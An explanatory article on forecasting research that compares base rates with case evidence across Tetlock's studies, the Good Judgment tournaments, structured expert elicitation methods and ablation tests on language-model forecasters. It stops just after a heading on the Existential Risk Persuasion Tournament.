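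*Mind Wide Open*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, describes this exercise and a similar one about the Japanese economy. In both, experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Caplan reports that foxes who specialized in the topic suffered most, while hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at unusual possibilities protected them. Tetlock's explanation is that vivid images and plausible plots make it "increasingly taxing" to keep every other possibility in mind.

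Specialists may also be better at filling in the details of a story, which would make it more convincing. The foxes' readiness to respond to new evidence, usually a strength, could then hurt their forecasts, because they may respond to imagined events as well. Imagining Alberta joining the United States doesn't make it more likely. A scenario should change a forecast only if it reveals a possibility or piece of evidence that the forecaster had overlooked.

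Scaling the answers back to 100% does not necessarily restore their accuracy. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After imagining five ways it could break up, the expert gives each of them 15% and leaves the chance of staying together at 80%. These answers total 155%, and dividing them by 1.55 makes the chance of a breakup 48%. Since Canada stayed together, the Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.23. Similarly, when Tetlock made his experts adjust their answers to total 100%, the foxes generally did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

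Several differences from Tetlock's exercise may explain why scenario training improved forecasts in the tournament. The trained forecasters had learned a general method and could decide when to use it, whereas Tetlock's experts had to work through a long list of stories about one question. The training also warned against the errors that Tetlock's exercise produced. The tournament website made all forecasters give probabilities that totaled 100%, which would have prevented the most obvious error, although the foxes' results suggest that this alone would not have been enough. Mellers and colleagues also compared trained people with untrained people, while Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with the ones they had made before the exercise.

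These explanations are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested them by comparing scenario training with and without the warnings. Scenario training also did not improve calibration in the tournament, so its success there does not contradict Tetlock's finding that stories can inflate probability estimates.

Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose writing plausible scenarios and then estimating how likely they are. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives the example of planning for COVID-19, whose scenarios included a quick return to normal and a long pandemic that undid globalization. Forecasts of nearer-term events could act as "signposts" showing which scenario was becoming more likely. The scenarios would then help forecasters choose which questions to ask, and their vividness would have less effect on the probability estimates.

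### Three years of incoming news

Moore and colleagues cite an early example from a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp. As psychologists learned more about a patient's life, their confidence in their diagnoses increased more than their accuracy did.

Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 tournament forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3%). Reviews of earlier research had found an average of about 9 points. As a question's closing date approached, confidence and accuracy rose together, and the gap between them stayed small and fairly constant.

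Most of these forecasters spent several hours a week reading news and researching their questions. If case evidence always made forecasters overconfident, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy should have grown as they learned more. The results are therefore the best evidence that people can use a lot of case evidence and stay well calibrated.

However, some of the rise in confidence came simply from the passage of time. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline gets easier as the deadline approaches. If a deadly confrontation at sea has a 20% chance of happening in four months, and the risk is the same every day, the chance falls to about 4% with three weeks left and no incident so far. A forecaster who adjusted only for the time left would correctly go from 80% to 96% confident that nothing would happen. Moore and colleagues count the passage of time as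 information, and their results do not separate its effect from that of news about the case.

The study didn't randomly vary how much news forecasters received, either. They looked for information when they thought it would help, and they could skip questions they found too hard. The study can show that confidence and accuracy rose together under these conditions, but not what would happen if every forecaster received the same dramatic article.

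Although forecasters were well calibrated on average, they were seriously overconfident when they felt certain. They expressed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of those, compared with 90% when they were 95% confident. Mellers and colleagues found that, in the first two years, forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. Someone who says 100% and is right 84% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.160, which would improve to 0.134 if they said 84%. Even forecasters who are well calibrated overall therefore have reason to be cautious when an early story seems to settle a question.

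It is not clear why these forecasters were so well calibrated. They received regular scores and public rankings, which should discourage exaggeration. If this feedback were the main reason, their calibration should have improved with years of experience, but it was good from the start and did not improve. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably better calibrated.

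The questions mostly concerned the near future and stayed open for an average of 114 days. Tetlock's earlier experts were overconfident by about 12 points on average, and by more than 20 points when they made long-term forecasts in their own fields. This gap is a reason not to apply the tournament results to distant events. A few later projects, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, have included questions about such events.

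### What accurate forecasters write

The explanations forecasters write give some idea of how the accurate ones combine base rates with case evidence. Karvetski and colleagues trained a computer program to recognize explanations that use a reference class. It learned from 200 examples to look for words such as "average", "past" and "between", and its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings. They used other software to measure dialectical complexity, their term for how far each writer weighed opposing arguments.

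The first study covered 485 people who had forecast in the 2019 tournament and were recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The second covered 1,948 forecaster-years from the Good Judgment Project, counting each person once for every year they took part. In both studies, more accurate forecasters used reference classes more often, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32. They also weighed opposing arguments more often, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Giving several reasons for the same conclusion correlated more weakly with accuracy in the first study, at 0.11.

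One forecaster weighed opposing arguments in a comment on the 2019 North Korea question. The forecaster noted that missile tests in 2017 had brought Trump to the negotiating table, and that Kim might return to the tactic now that Trump was distracted. But the forecaster also argued that too much attention could get North Korea into trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely. The forecaster used the striking case of the 2017 tests without treating it as decisive. A reminder to think about the other side's arguments encourages the same habit, and Brenner and colleagues found that it reduced the bias from one-sided evidence.

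Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports a similar pattern among Tetlock's foxes, who often used words such as "although", "but" and "however" when they explained their forecasts.

Accurate forecasters used more than base rates. In the second study, they included more links to sources and more quotations in their explanations. The superforecasters, whom the project selected from the top 2% of the previous year's forecasters, made an average of 7.8 predictions per question in their first year together, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists time spent thinking and frequent updating among the best predictors of accuracy. This suggests that good forecasters look for a lot of case evidence and keep adjusting to it. But sources and quotations did not predict accuracy in the first study, perhaps because forecasters could all read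 each other's explanations, so a useful link soon reached the whole group.

### Does using reference classes cause accuracy?

People who write more have more chances to mention a reference class, and they may also be more careful forecasters. In the first study, the length of explanations had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy and of more than 0.70 with the use of reference classes. Karvetski and colleagues showed that reference classes predicted accuracy significantly better than length did, but this does not show how much of the relationship remains among people who write equally long explanations. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives an estimate. Taking 0.70 as the correlation between length and reference classes, the result is

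(0.18 − 0.70 × 0.12) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.12²)) ≈ 0.14

So length explains only part of the relationship. The remaining correlation of 0.14 is weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in accuracy between people.

The larger correlation of 0.32 in the second study is also hard to interpret because it combines untrained people working alone with trained teams and superforecasters. The better groups received more instruction and discussed their reasoning with teammates, and the superforecasters were chosen for their past accuracy. Any habit more common in those groups would be correlated with accuracy, whether or not it helped.

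Karvetski and colleagues also estimated the effect of each condition separately, which allows a rough check. In the table, accuracy is in standard deviations. The use of reference classes is the change in the program's score, which runs from 0 to 1, after adjusting for length.

| Condition | Change in accuracy | Change in use of reference classes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Working in a team | 0.18 | 0.02 |
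| Being a superforecaster | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Being judged on following the training | 0.04 | 0.02 |

All four conditions increased the use of reference classes by about the same small amount, but their effects on accuracy were very different, so something other than the frequency of reference classes must explain most of that variation. Forecasters in the last group knew that raters would judge their explanations by how well they followed the training guidelines. They wrote about 21 more words per explanation and mentioned more reference classes, but this did little to improve their accuracy. People can apparently learn to write like good forecasters without forecasting much better. The program may also miss what matters, because it can detect that someone mentioned a past frequency but not whether they chose a sensible class.

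Asking forecasters what they did also has problems. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used in each explanation. Only using reference classes was significantly associated with better scores. The advice about powerful people and institutions, which concerns the details of the case, had no clear association with accuracy. Reviewing past mistakes was associated with worse scores, probably because people do that after a bad forecast. Considering other perspectives was also associated with worse scores, which seems to conflict with Karvetski and colleagues' finding about opposing arguments.

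The ticks may not describe what people really did. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between the ticks and the program's scores. The program's scores also predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.15 for the ticks.

### Base rate first, adjustment second

Superforecasters commonly recommend finding the base rate first, then adjusting it for the case. *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, popularized this routine. Kokotajlo (2019) examines the project's lessons in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, using that book, the academic papers and an interview with a superforecaster. Interviews with successful forecasters and records of their work can show that they use a routine, but not that it made them successful.

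None of the studies described here isolates the effect of whether forecasters consider the base rate or the case first. Woerner's experiment varied whether people received a base rate, but not when they considered the case. The project's training combined reference classes with averaging, models and warnings about bias, and Chang and colleagues and Moore and colleagues both say they cannot tell which parts worked. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed only the first explanation each person wrote for a question, which leaves out most of the later adjustments. Their program also did not record whether the reference class or the case came first.

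There are still reasons to expect the order to matter. People tend to stay close to the first number they consider, which psychologists call anchoring. If forecasters start from a base rate and adjust too little for good evidence, they should still do at least as well as the base rate on average, as in the dilution example. But they may do worse than the base rate alone if they start from a vivid story and adjust too little for the base rate. Karvetski and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Pavel Atanasov and others, which found that forecasters who update in small steps are more accurate. That finding is consistent with the routine, although people who make small updates may differ from others in many ways.

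A direct test could give two groups of randomly chosen forecasters the same base rate and case evidence in opposite orders, and give a third group only the base rate. It would need enough questions with real outcomes to measure calibration. Repeating the test with randomly chosen cases and with cases chosen for their persuasiveness would show whether the order also protects against biased case selection.

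Even without such a test, the routine is useful because a forecaster who starts from a base rate can work out how strong the case evidence would have to be to justify a given forecast. Chang and colleagues apply this to the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. They estimate that about 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 17% of countries in the Middle East did. Raising the probability from 17% to 90% would require evidence about 45 times as likely if Iraq had the weapons as if it did not.

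Chang and colleagues chose the example knowing that Iraq had no such weapons, and Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s justified a higher starting point than a count of countries gives. But the calculation lets an analyst ask specifically whether the intelligence reports support a ratio of 45. Even many reports might fall far short of that if someone had selected them from a much larger number because they pointed to weapons.

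## How expert elicitation handles selected evidence

Tournament forecasts can be checked within months, but regulators and engineers often need probabilities for questions with little data and no early answer, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. They may then use structured expert elicitation, in which an organizer follows a fixed procedure to ask several specialists for probabilities or ranges. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare three established procedures: SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical model. A hand-picked case can enter any of them through the material the organizers supply or through an expert's memory.

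### What the experts see

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. NICE DSU's *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, British guidance on estimating how long patients will live, includes a protocol adapted from SHELF. The organizers summarize the relevant evidence in a dossier for the experts and train them in judging probabilities. Under SHELF, each expert first makes a private judgment. The experts then discuss their judgments and try to agree on one probability distribution.

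The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) also uses the Sheffield method. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) calls for risk models to use systematically reviewed evidence, and for expert judgment where such evidence is limited. A systematic review finds studies by a rule fixed in advance, which leaves little room for hand-picking. But organizers turn to experts when there are few such studies, so the dossier's writers must choose which partial or indirect evidence to include. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) reports that two of EFSA's 12 courses taught dossier writing.

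A shared dossier prevents experts from disagreeing because they have read different things, but it can lead them all to make the same error. Suppose the dossier describes the success picked from 20 tries in the earlier example, without mentioning the other tries. If ten experts all assume it was the result of a single random try, each will forecast 71% instead of 28%. Averaging their forecasts doesn't help, because averaging cancels errors only when they differ.

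Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a procedure named for its steps, Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Experts first investigate the question independently and give a private estimate. They then receive feedback on the group's estimates, discuss the question with a facilitator, and give a second estimate anonymously. The organizers average the second estimates without asking the experts to agree. Experts can therefore start from different evidence and use the discussion to find out what they have missed.

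In Cooke's model, the organizers test how well each expert judges uncertainty and give more weight to those who do it better. The experts don't see each other's answers or revise their own after a debate.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The test uses calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organizers know or will soon learn. One question for food safety experts was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. An expert usually answers each question with three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest, so the lowest and highest form a 90% range.

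The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing these shares with the results:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, using a standard chi-squared approximation with three degrees of freedom. Higher scores are better. The table applies the formula to three invented experts who each answer ten questions.

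| Expert | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |
| Cal | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.024 |

Half of the true values fell outside Ben's 90% ranges, so his calibration score is very low. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a measure of how informative their ranges are, and narrower ranges count as more informative. If Ana and Ben are equally informative, Ana gets 98% of the weight. Doubling Ben's informativeness, which roughly means halving the width of his ranges, would raise his share only from 2% to 4%. The model can also drop experts whose scores fall below a cutoff.

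Cal's ranges contained every answer, but nine of the ten answers were in the lower half, so Cal was consistently guessing too high. A low score can therefore come from a consistent bias as well as from overconfidence. The score also depends on the number of questions. If Ben did equally badly on 20 questions, his score would fall to about 0.0001.

Weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions might reduce the influence of an expert who habitually overreacts to striking cases, if the habit also affects those answers. It does not protect against a dossier that is slanted on the main question, because experts can do well on every calibration question and still all be misled by the same dossier.

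### How well calibrated are the experts?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 for calibration, though only about 5% of well-calibrated experts should score that low. A likely cause is the common error of giving ranges that are too narrow, but some of these experts may have been more like Cal than Ben.

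The true proportion may also be lower because the score treats the questions as independent, and Calleo points out that they often aren't. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked how many terrorist attacks had occurred in various regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would push many answers above everyone's ranges at once, making well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, the score wrongly rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts instead of 5%. Correcting for this in three real studies raised some individual scores but did not reverse the conclusion about any panel, so the scoring method alone is unlikely to explain experts' poor calibration.

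### Does weighting by performance help?

In an early comparison, Cooke and Louis Goossens found that weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount this result. Cooke and Goossens compared the two methods using the same score that determines the performance weights, and they tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them.

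A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to score the forecasts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews the dispute that followed. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the forecast for that question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis of 28 studies, but none when they expanded it to 40.

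Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses come up heads. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. Removing a tail leaves one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The test then scores that forecast on the tail it removed. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

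Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they set the weights on eight, tested them on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 after Cooke and colleagues added later studies.

But performance weights did not improve calibration in these tests. Their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Their combined score was higher because they produced more informative ranges. This helps someone who needs a usable range, but it is no reason to expect better-calibrated forecasts.

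Critics also doubt that experts differ in skill consistently enough to justify weighting them differently. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, creating 1,000 imaginary panels for each study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts did consistently better across a study's calibration questions. Related questions could still produce some of that consistency, since an expert who happened to guess high would do well on all of them if a worldwide surge raised all the answers. Calleo makes a similar objection to testing the weights on randomly chosen questions. It is also uncertain whether the same experts would do better on the main question, whose answer usually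 stays unknown.

### Has anyone varied the dossier?

None of the studies described here compared experts given a balanced dossier with experts given one containing hand-picked cases, or compared elicitation with and without such cases. Their evidence is about expert judgment in general. In their 2021 review, Hanea and colleagues list open questions about facilitators, panel size, question formats, training, discussion and methods of combining answers, but none about the evidence that experts see. They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody has compared the elicitation protocols in an experiment large enough to give a clear answer.

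Without such tests, a shared dossier works only if its writers choose the evidence fairly or the experts notice what is missing. According to the review, the analyst and facilitator should preferably have no stake in the decision, which should reduce deliberate slanting. A neutral organizer can still include a famous success and overlook unpublished failures. The experts may not correct for this, since many of Enke's participants didn't, even when they knew the selection rule.

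Researchers could use an existing study design to test how dossiers affect calibration. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a project in which 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Because such estimates can be checked against what happened, researchers running a similar project could give half of the groups a dossier with representative cases and the other half one with hand-picked cases, then compare their calibration. They would need more than 14 events, because so few would make the comparison imprecise.

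### Does discussion spread an anecdote or correct it?

All three protocols collect a private estimate before any debate, which initially limits the influence of a single story. Suppose nine of ten experts say 20%, and the tenth has a striking case in mind and says 70%. The average is 25%. If the tenth expert persuades four colleagues to say 70% during the discussion, the average rises to 45%. If a colleague instead points out that the case is unusual and the tenth expert drops to 20%, the average falls to 20%.

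The best practical data come from the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analyzed the forecasts of 150 participants who used IDEA in groups of about ten. Participants could post comments and links on a website between their first and second estimates. Most of those who changed their forecasts improved their Brier scores. So discussion seems to correct more errors than it spreads, at least among people whose only goal is accuracy.

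The study had no group that made a second estimate without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. People who posted more comments and looked at more links had better scores, but that may be because they were more diligent.

According to the 2021 review, a few sets of IDEA data indicate that experts stay close to their first estimates unless they hear good reasons to move. That should protect a group against weak anecdotes, but a vivid case can sound like a good reason. Agreement is also not a reliable sign that the group has checked the case. In the Delphi method, where experts see each other's answers over several rounds without meeting, estimates can converge without becoming more accurate.

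Discussion also made the tournament forecasters more confident, as they gave narrower ranges around their second estimates. Hanea and colleagues suspect that forecasters narrowed their ranges after seeing other people's, because those who participated more in the discussion did not give noticeably narrower ones. Greater confidence did not reliably indicate greater accuracy or better calibration in this group. If a striking case persuaded several members, their agreement could therefore make the group more confident in a worse forecast. The researchers counted comments and links but did not trace individual examples through discussions, so their study cannot show how often this happened.

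## Tests on AI forecasters with and without case evidence

Language models make it easy to vary the evidence that a forecaster sees. A model can forecast an event after reading a set of news articles and then forecast it again without them, with no memory of the first attempt, which a person can't do. Researchers call this kind of test an ablation, and they also use it to test base rates, instructions and note-taking. In nearly all the tests below, the articles came from ordinary searches and nobody chose them to support a particular answer, so the results concern case evidence in general, not hand-picked cases.

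### Keeping the answer out of the test

Researchers usually test models on past questions to get results quickly, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training. To avoid this, they use questions about events after its training data ends. Web pages that reveal the outcome are harder to exclude, because a publisher can update an article without changing its date.

Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system on 400 past questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. The system searched only for pages dated before the forecast, and a second model discarded pages that mentioned later events. A third model audited the 1,375 search results that passed this filter and found that 21 (1.5%) still contained later information. If these leaks were spread evenly, a forecast based on 20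 results would have a 26% chance of including at least one, though many leaks would not reveal the answer. When Murphy let the system search up to the present, where it could find later information, its Brier score on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites improved from 0.025 to 0.008.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared models on 334 questions with news collected afterwards and 130 with news collected on the day each question opened. The models did about equally well on both sets, which is only mildly reassuring because the sets contained different questions.

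The choice of questions can also bias a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions written from news articles tend to be about things that happened. If an article reports a minister's resignation in March, a question writer may ask whether the minister will resign by April. A base rate for resignations would give a low probability, but the answer would be yes. Forecasting from reference classes did extremely badly on one such set of questions. Such a test would make striking news look more reliable than it is.

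### Removing web search and the belief record

Half of Murphy's questions came from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting sites. The other half, called dataset questions, were about series of data, for example whether a share price would be higher on a given date. The system searched in up to ten steps, each time updating a belief record containing its probability, its confidence, the evidence for and against, and open questions.

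Murphy reports results on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Removing web search lowered the score by 4.6 points, and removing the belief record lowered it by 3.0. Both drops were statistically significant. The table converts the results back to Brier scores.

| Version | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.052 | 0.146 |
| Without web search | 0.098 | 0.151 |
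| Without the belief record | 0.065 | 0.175 |

About 12% of the market questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who knew this and always said 12% would have scored 0.106. Without search, the system did little better than that. Search cut its score almost in half, which strongly suggests that case evidence can improve on a base rate. Some of the benefit may have come from past frequencies or other people's forecasts that the system found online.

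Search made no clear difference on dataset questions. News rarely helps anyone predict a share price, and Murphy had already switched search off for questions about temperatures at French weather stations, because the results added noise that overrode the statistical signal. For the temperature questions, the system counted how often the temperature around the same date in earlier years had been above the current reading. This method scored 0.167, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

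The version without a belief record could still search, but it only accumulated the text it found. Its worse scores suggest that writing down evidence on both sides helps a model weigh what it reads. Because the test removed the whole record at once, it can't show whether the list of opposing evidence, the running probability or something else improved the scores.

One of Murphy's illustrations shows how a striking fact can mislead even a system that keeps such a record. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the system lowered its forecast to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found Donald Trump's executive order and a report that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised the forecast to 65%. That jump would be right only if the evidence was about 35 times as likely in a world where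 WorldAtlas would change its map as in one where it would not. Several searches later, the system found that the site used fixed map images, which take longer to update, and it finished at 28%. WorldAtlas did not display the name before the deadline. Five runs with different searches averaged 57%, for a Brier score of 0.32.

### Supplying a base rate or asking for one

Murphy also gave models base rates for different types of dataset question. For example, the rate was 99% for a swimmer keeping a world record and zero for a tenfold surge in a country's conflict events. Using these rates as the forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.174. A model with no search or other tools scored 0.162 on its own but 0.231 when given the rates, which was worse than either alone. Murphy's explanation is that the rates were not specific to each question and the model had no way to check them. The rates had almost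 no effect on the full system, which could look up better data. The rates came from all the available ForecastBench questions, so they may have included some hindsight.

The model made its forecasts worse by adjusting the base rates. It would have scored 0.174 if it had left them alone, and it had no new evidence to justify changing them.

Asking a model to find its own base rate seems to do little for its accuracy. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions. One prompt followed superforecasters' advice to start with the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the particular case. It improved the Brier score by 0.011. A prompt about frequencies improved it by 0.014, and one about using several reference classes improved it by 0.004. None of these differences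 was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes slight benefits from base rates.

Prompting the models to use Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030, which was significant. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain question. The models may have invented likelihood ratios that were too large, although Schoenegger and colleagues did not test this explanation. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

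The models in that experiment also saw no news, so the experiment could not show whether thinking about base rates protects a forecaster from a vivid story. Two later papers, *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tell models to set the outside view first because it keeps "a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating". Both gave this instruction whether or not the models saw news, so neither tested whether it works. Every version of Murphy's system was also told to begin with a base rate.

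### When news helps and when it misleads

*Forecast-Dojo* covers 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket between March and May 2026. Twelve models forecast each event on several dates, either from the question alone or with tools for searching a news archive and running calculations. The tools improved the Brier scores of all 12. The most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 0.650 to 0.554. The worst possible score is 2, and giving every option equal probability would score 0.771.

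Scores also improved more from one forecast date to the next when more new evidence had arrived, by an average of 0.071 when there was the most and 0.007 when there was the least. Without tools, scores hardly changed between dates. Ye, Wang and colleagues kept only events for which the archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast, and they favored dates with more news and larger market movements, so news would probably help less with randomly selected questions and dates.

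*ALPHABET* separates finding evidence from using it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues saved the articles that one model found and gave them to other models, which could not search for more. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.725 with the question alone, 0.623 with another model's articles, and 0.612 with articles from a version of that other model trained to forecast. Having articles therefore mattered much more than which of the two models found them. Neither collection was meant to persuade, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of one-sided articles. The same method could test hand-picked cases directly, by giving a model either a balanced set of articles or a set that favored one answer.

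*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others. It attributes the harm to models giving too much weight to rumors or the latest events, and to "definition drift", in which a model loses track of what a term in the question means. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which also concerns news that makes forecasts less accurate, includes a prompt warning that most such questions resolve "no" and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The warning makes sense because editors choose stories partly because they are interesting, so a possible coup gets attention even if it is unlikely. Several articles may also repeat the same rumor without adding independent evidence.

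Asking a model to write its forecast as a story can make the forecast worse even when the evidence stays the same. Lu gave models up to 30 article summaries per question and asked for a direct forecast. Lu also asked them to use the same summaries to write a scene, set on the day the answer was known, in which two famous forecasters discussed the result. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 for direct forecasts and 0.199 for the scenes (lower is better), and most of the other models also did worse with the scenes. The story format may not be the only cause, because Lu also told the models in the story prompt that the forecasters were never wrong, which may have encouraged overconfidence.

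### Accuracy and calibration

The removal tests mostly report overall accuracy and don't separate calibration from resolution, but *Forecast-Dojo* contains one indirect sign of miscalibration. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 made the right outcome its first choice 34% of the time, compared with 23% for random guessing. Yet its Brier score was 0.805, worse than the 0.771 from equal probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster would do no worse on average than equal probabilities, so the model must have been miscalibrated. With tools, its score improved to 0.655. Better calibration could explain part of this gain, but the published scores don't show how much.

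Researchers can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards, using its record on other questions. Murphy used a method called Platt scaling:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

The values of a and b come from past forecasts and outcomes. If a is 0.5 and b is zero, a forecast of 80% becomes 67%, which would suit a model whose 80% forecasts come true two-thirds of the time. But the same correction turns 1% into 9%. That would be too high for a question such as whether a vaccine for a particular disease will appear within three months, where 1% may be about right.

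Murphy therefore added a separate correction for each source of questions and shrank these corrections toward zero to avoid fitting noise. On dataset questions, this improved the score of the model that had done badly with the supplied base rates from 0.231 to 0.186, while a single correction for all sources improved it only to 0.228. Both scores were still worse than the 0.174 from the base rates alone. Neither method made much difference to the full system's accuracy. In a separate check on a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, the source-specific corrections reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 5.5 percentage points to 4.3.

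Training can change a model's calibration without changing which outcome it rates most likely. *ALPHABET* compares two ways of rewarding a model for good forecasts. A common method divides the rewards by how much they vary within a group of attempts, which changes how strongly the model learns from different outcomes. In one pair of tests, the Brier score was worse with this division (0.779) than without it (0.687), but the share of correct first choices did not differ significantly. The forecasts from the model trained with the division had become too extreme, and most of the loss came from poorer calibration.

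### Comparisons with superforecasters and markets

On 20 April 2026, the median superforecaster forecast led the ForecastBench leaderboard with a difficulty-adjusted index score of 70.9. The best AI system, Cassi's, scored 67.9. Murphy's system scored 71.0 in its own test, level with the superforecasters, but Murphy cautions that the questions and dates were different, and the test used past questions. The superforecasters' score also included only 56 market forecasts. Lu had expected models to match superforecasters' accuracy before May 2027 if their scores kept improving at a steady rate, so Murphy's result may put them ahead of that schedule.

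Many of the leading AI systems had seen the market's probability, which is already a strong forecast. Repeating it gave a Brier score of 0.034 on Murphy's market questions. None of the four other systems did significantly better than that, but Murphy's system scored 0.022, so its research improved on the market's forecast. In *Forecast-Dojo*, where models could not see the market's probabilities, all 12 did worse than the market. The best model scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. Traders may have had information that was not in the news archive.

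### How far the results apply to people

Models differ from people most clearly in what they know before reading any articles. A model without search may know nothing about the past several months, while a person who avoids the news for a day still has a good idea of the state of the world. Removing a model's articles therefore takes away background as well as details of the case. *Forecast-Dojo* offers some support for this. Among its five proprietary models, the tools improved scores least (by 0.096) for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose knowledge ended in February 2026, and most (by 0.159) for Claude Opus 4.6, whose knowledge ended in May 2025. The models also differ in other ways, but the gain from news in these tests is probably larger than what a well-informed person would get from reading a few more articles.

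Calibration is even harder to compare between models and people. An error caused by the way a developer scales rewards has no obvious human equivalent, and a correction fitted to one model may not work for another model, let alone a person. The findings about rumors and stories are more likely to carry over, because the models' errors resemble ones that psychologists have found in people. But similar errors can have different causes, and a prompt that fixes an error in a model may not work as advice to a human forecaster.

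## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

People have made dated forecasts about AI for several years, and enough have come due to start scoring them. AI is a hard test for base rates because it has changed so fast. Most of the forecasters found their own evidence, so the results are mainly about base rates and case evidence in general. A few pieces of evidence were closer to hand-picked cases, such as a test result that a company chose to announce and an executive's prediction that changed one forecaster's mind.

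### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

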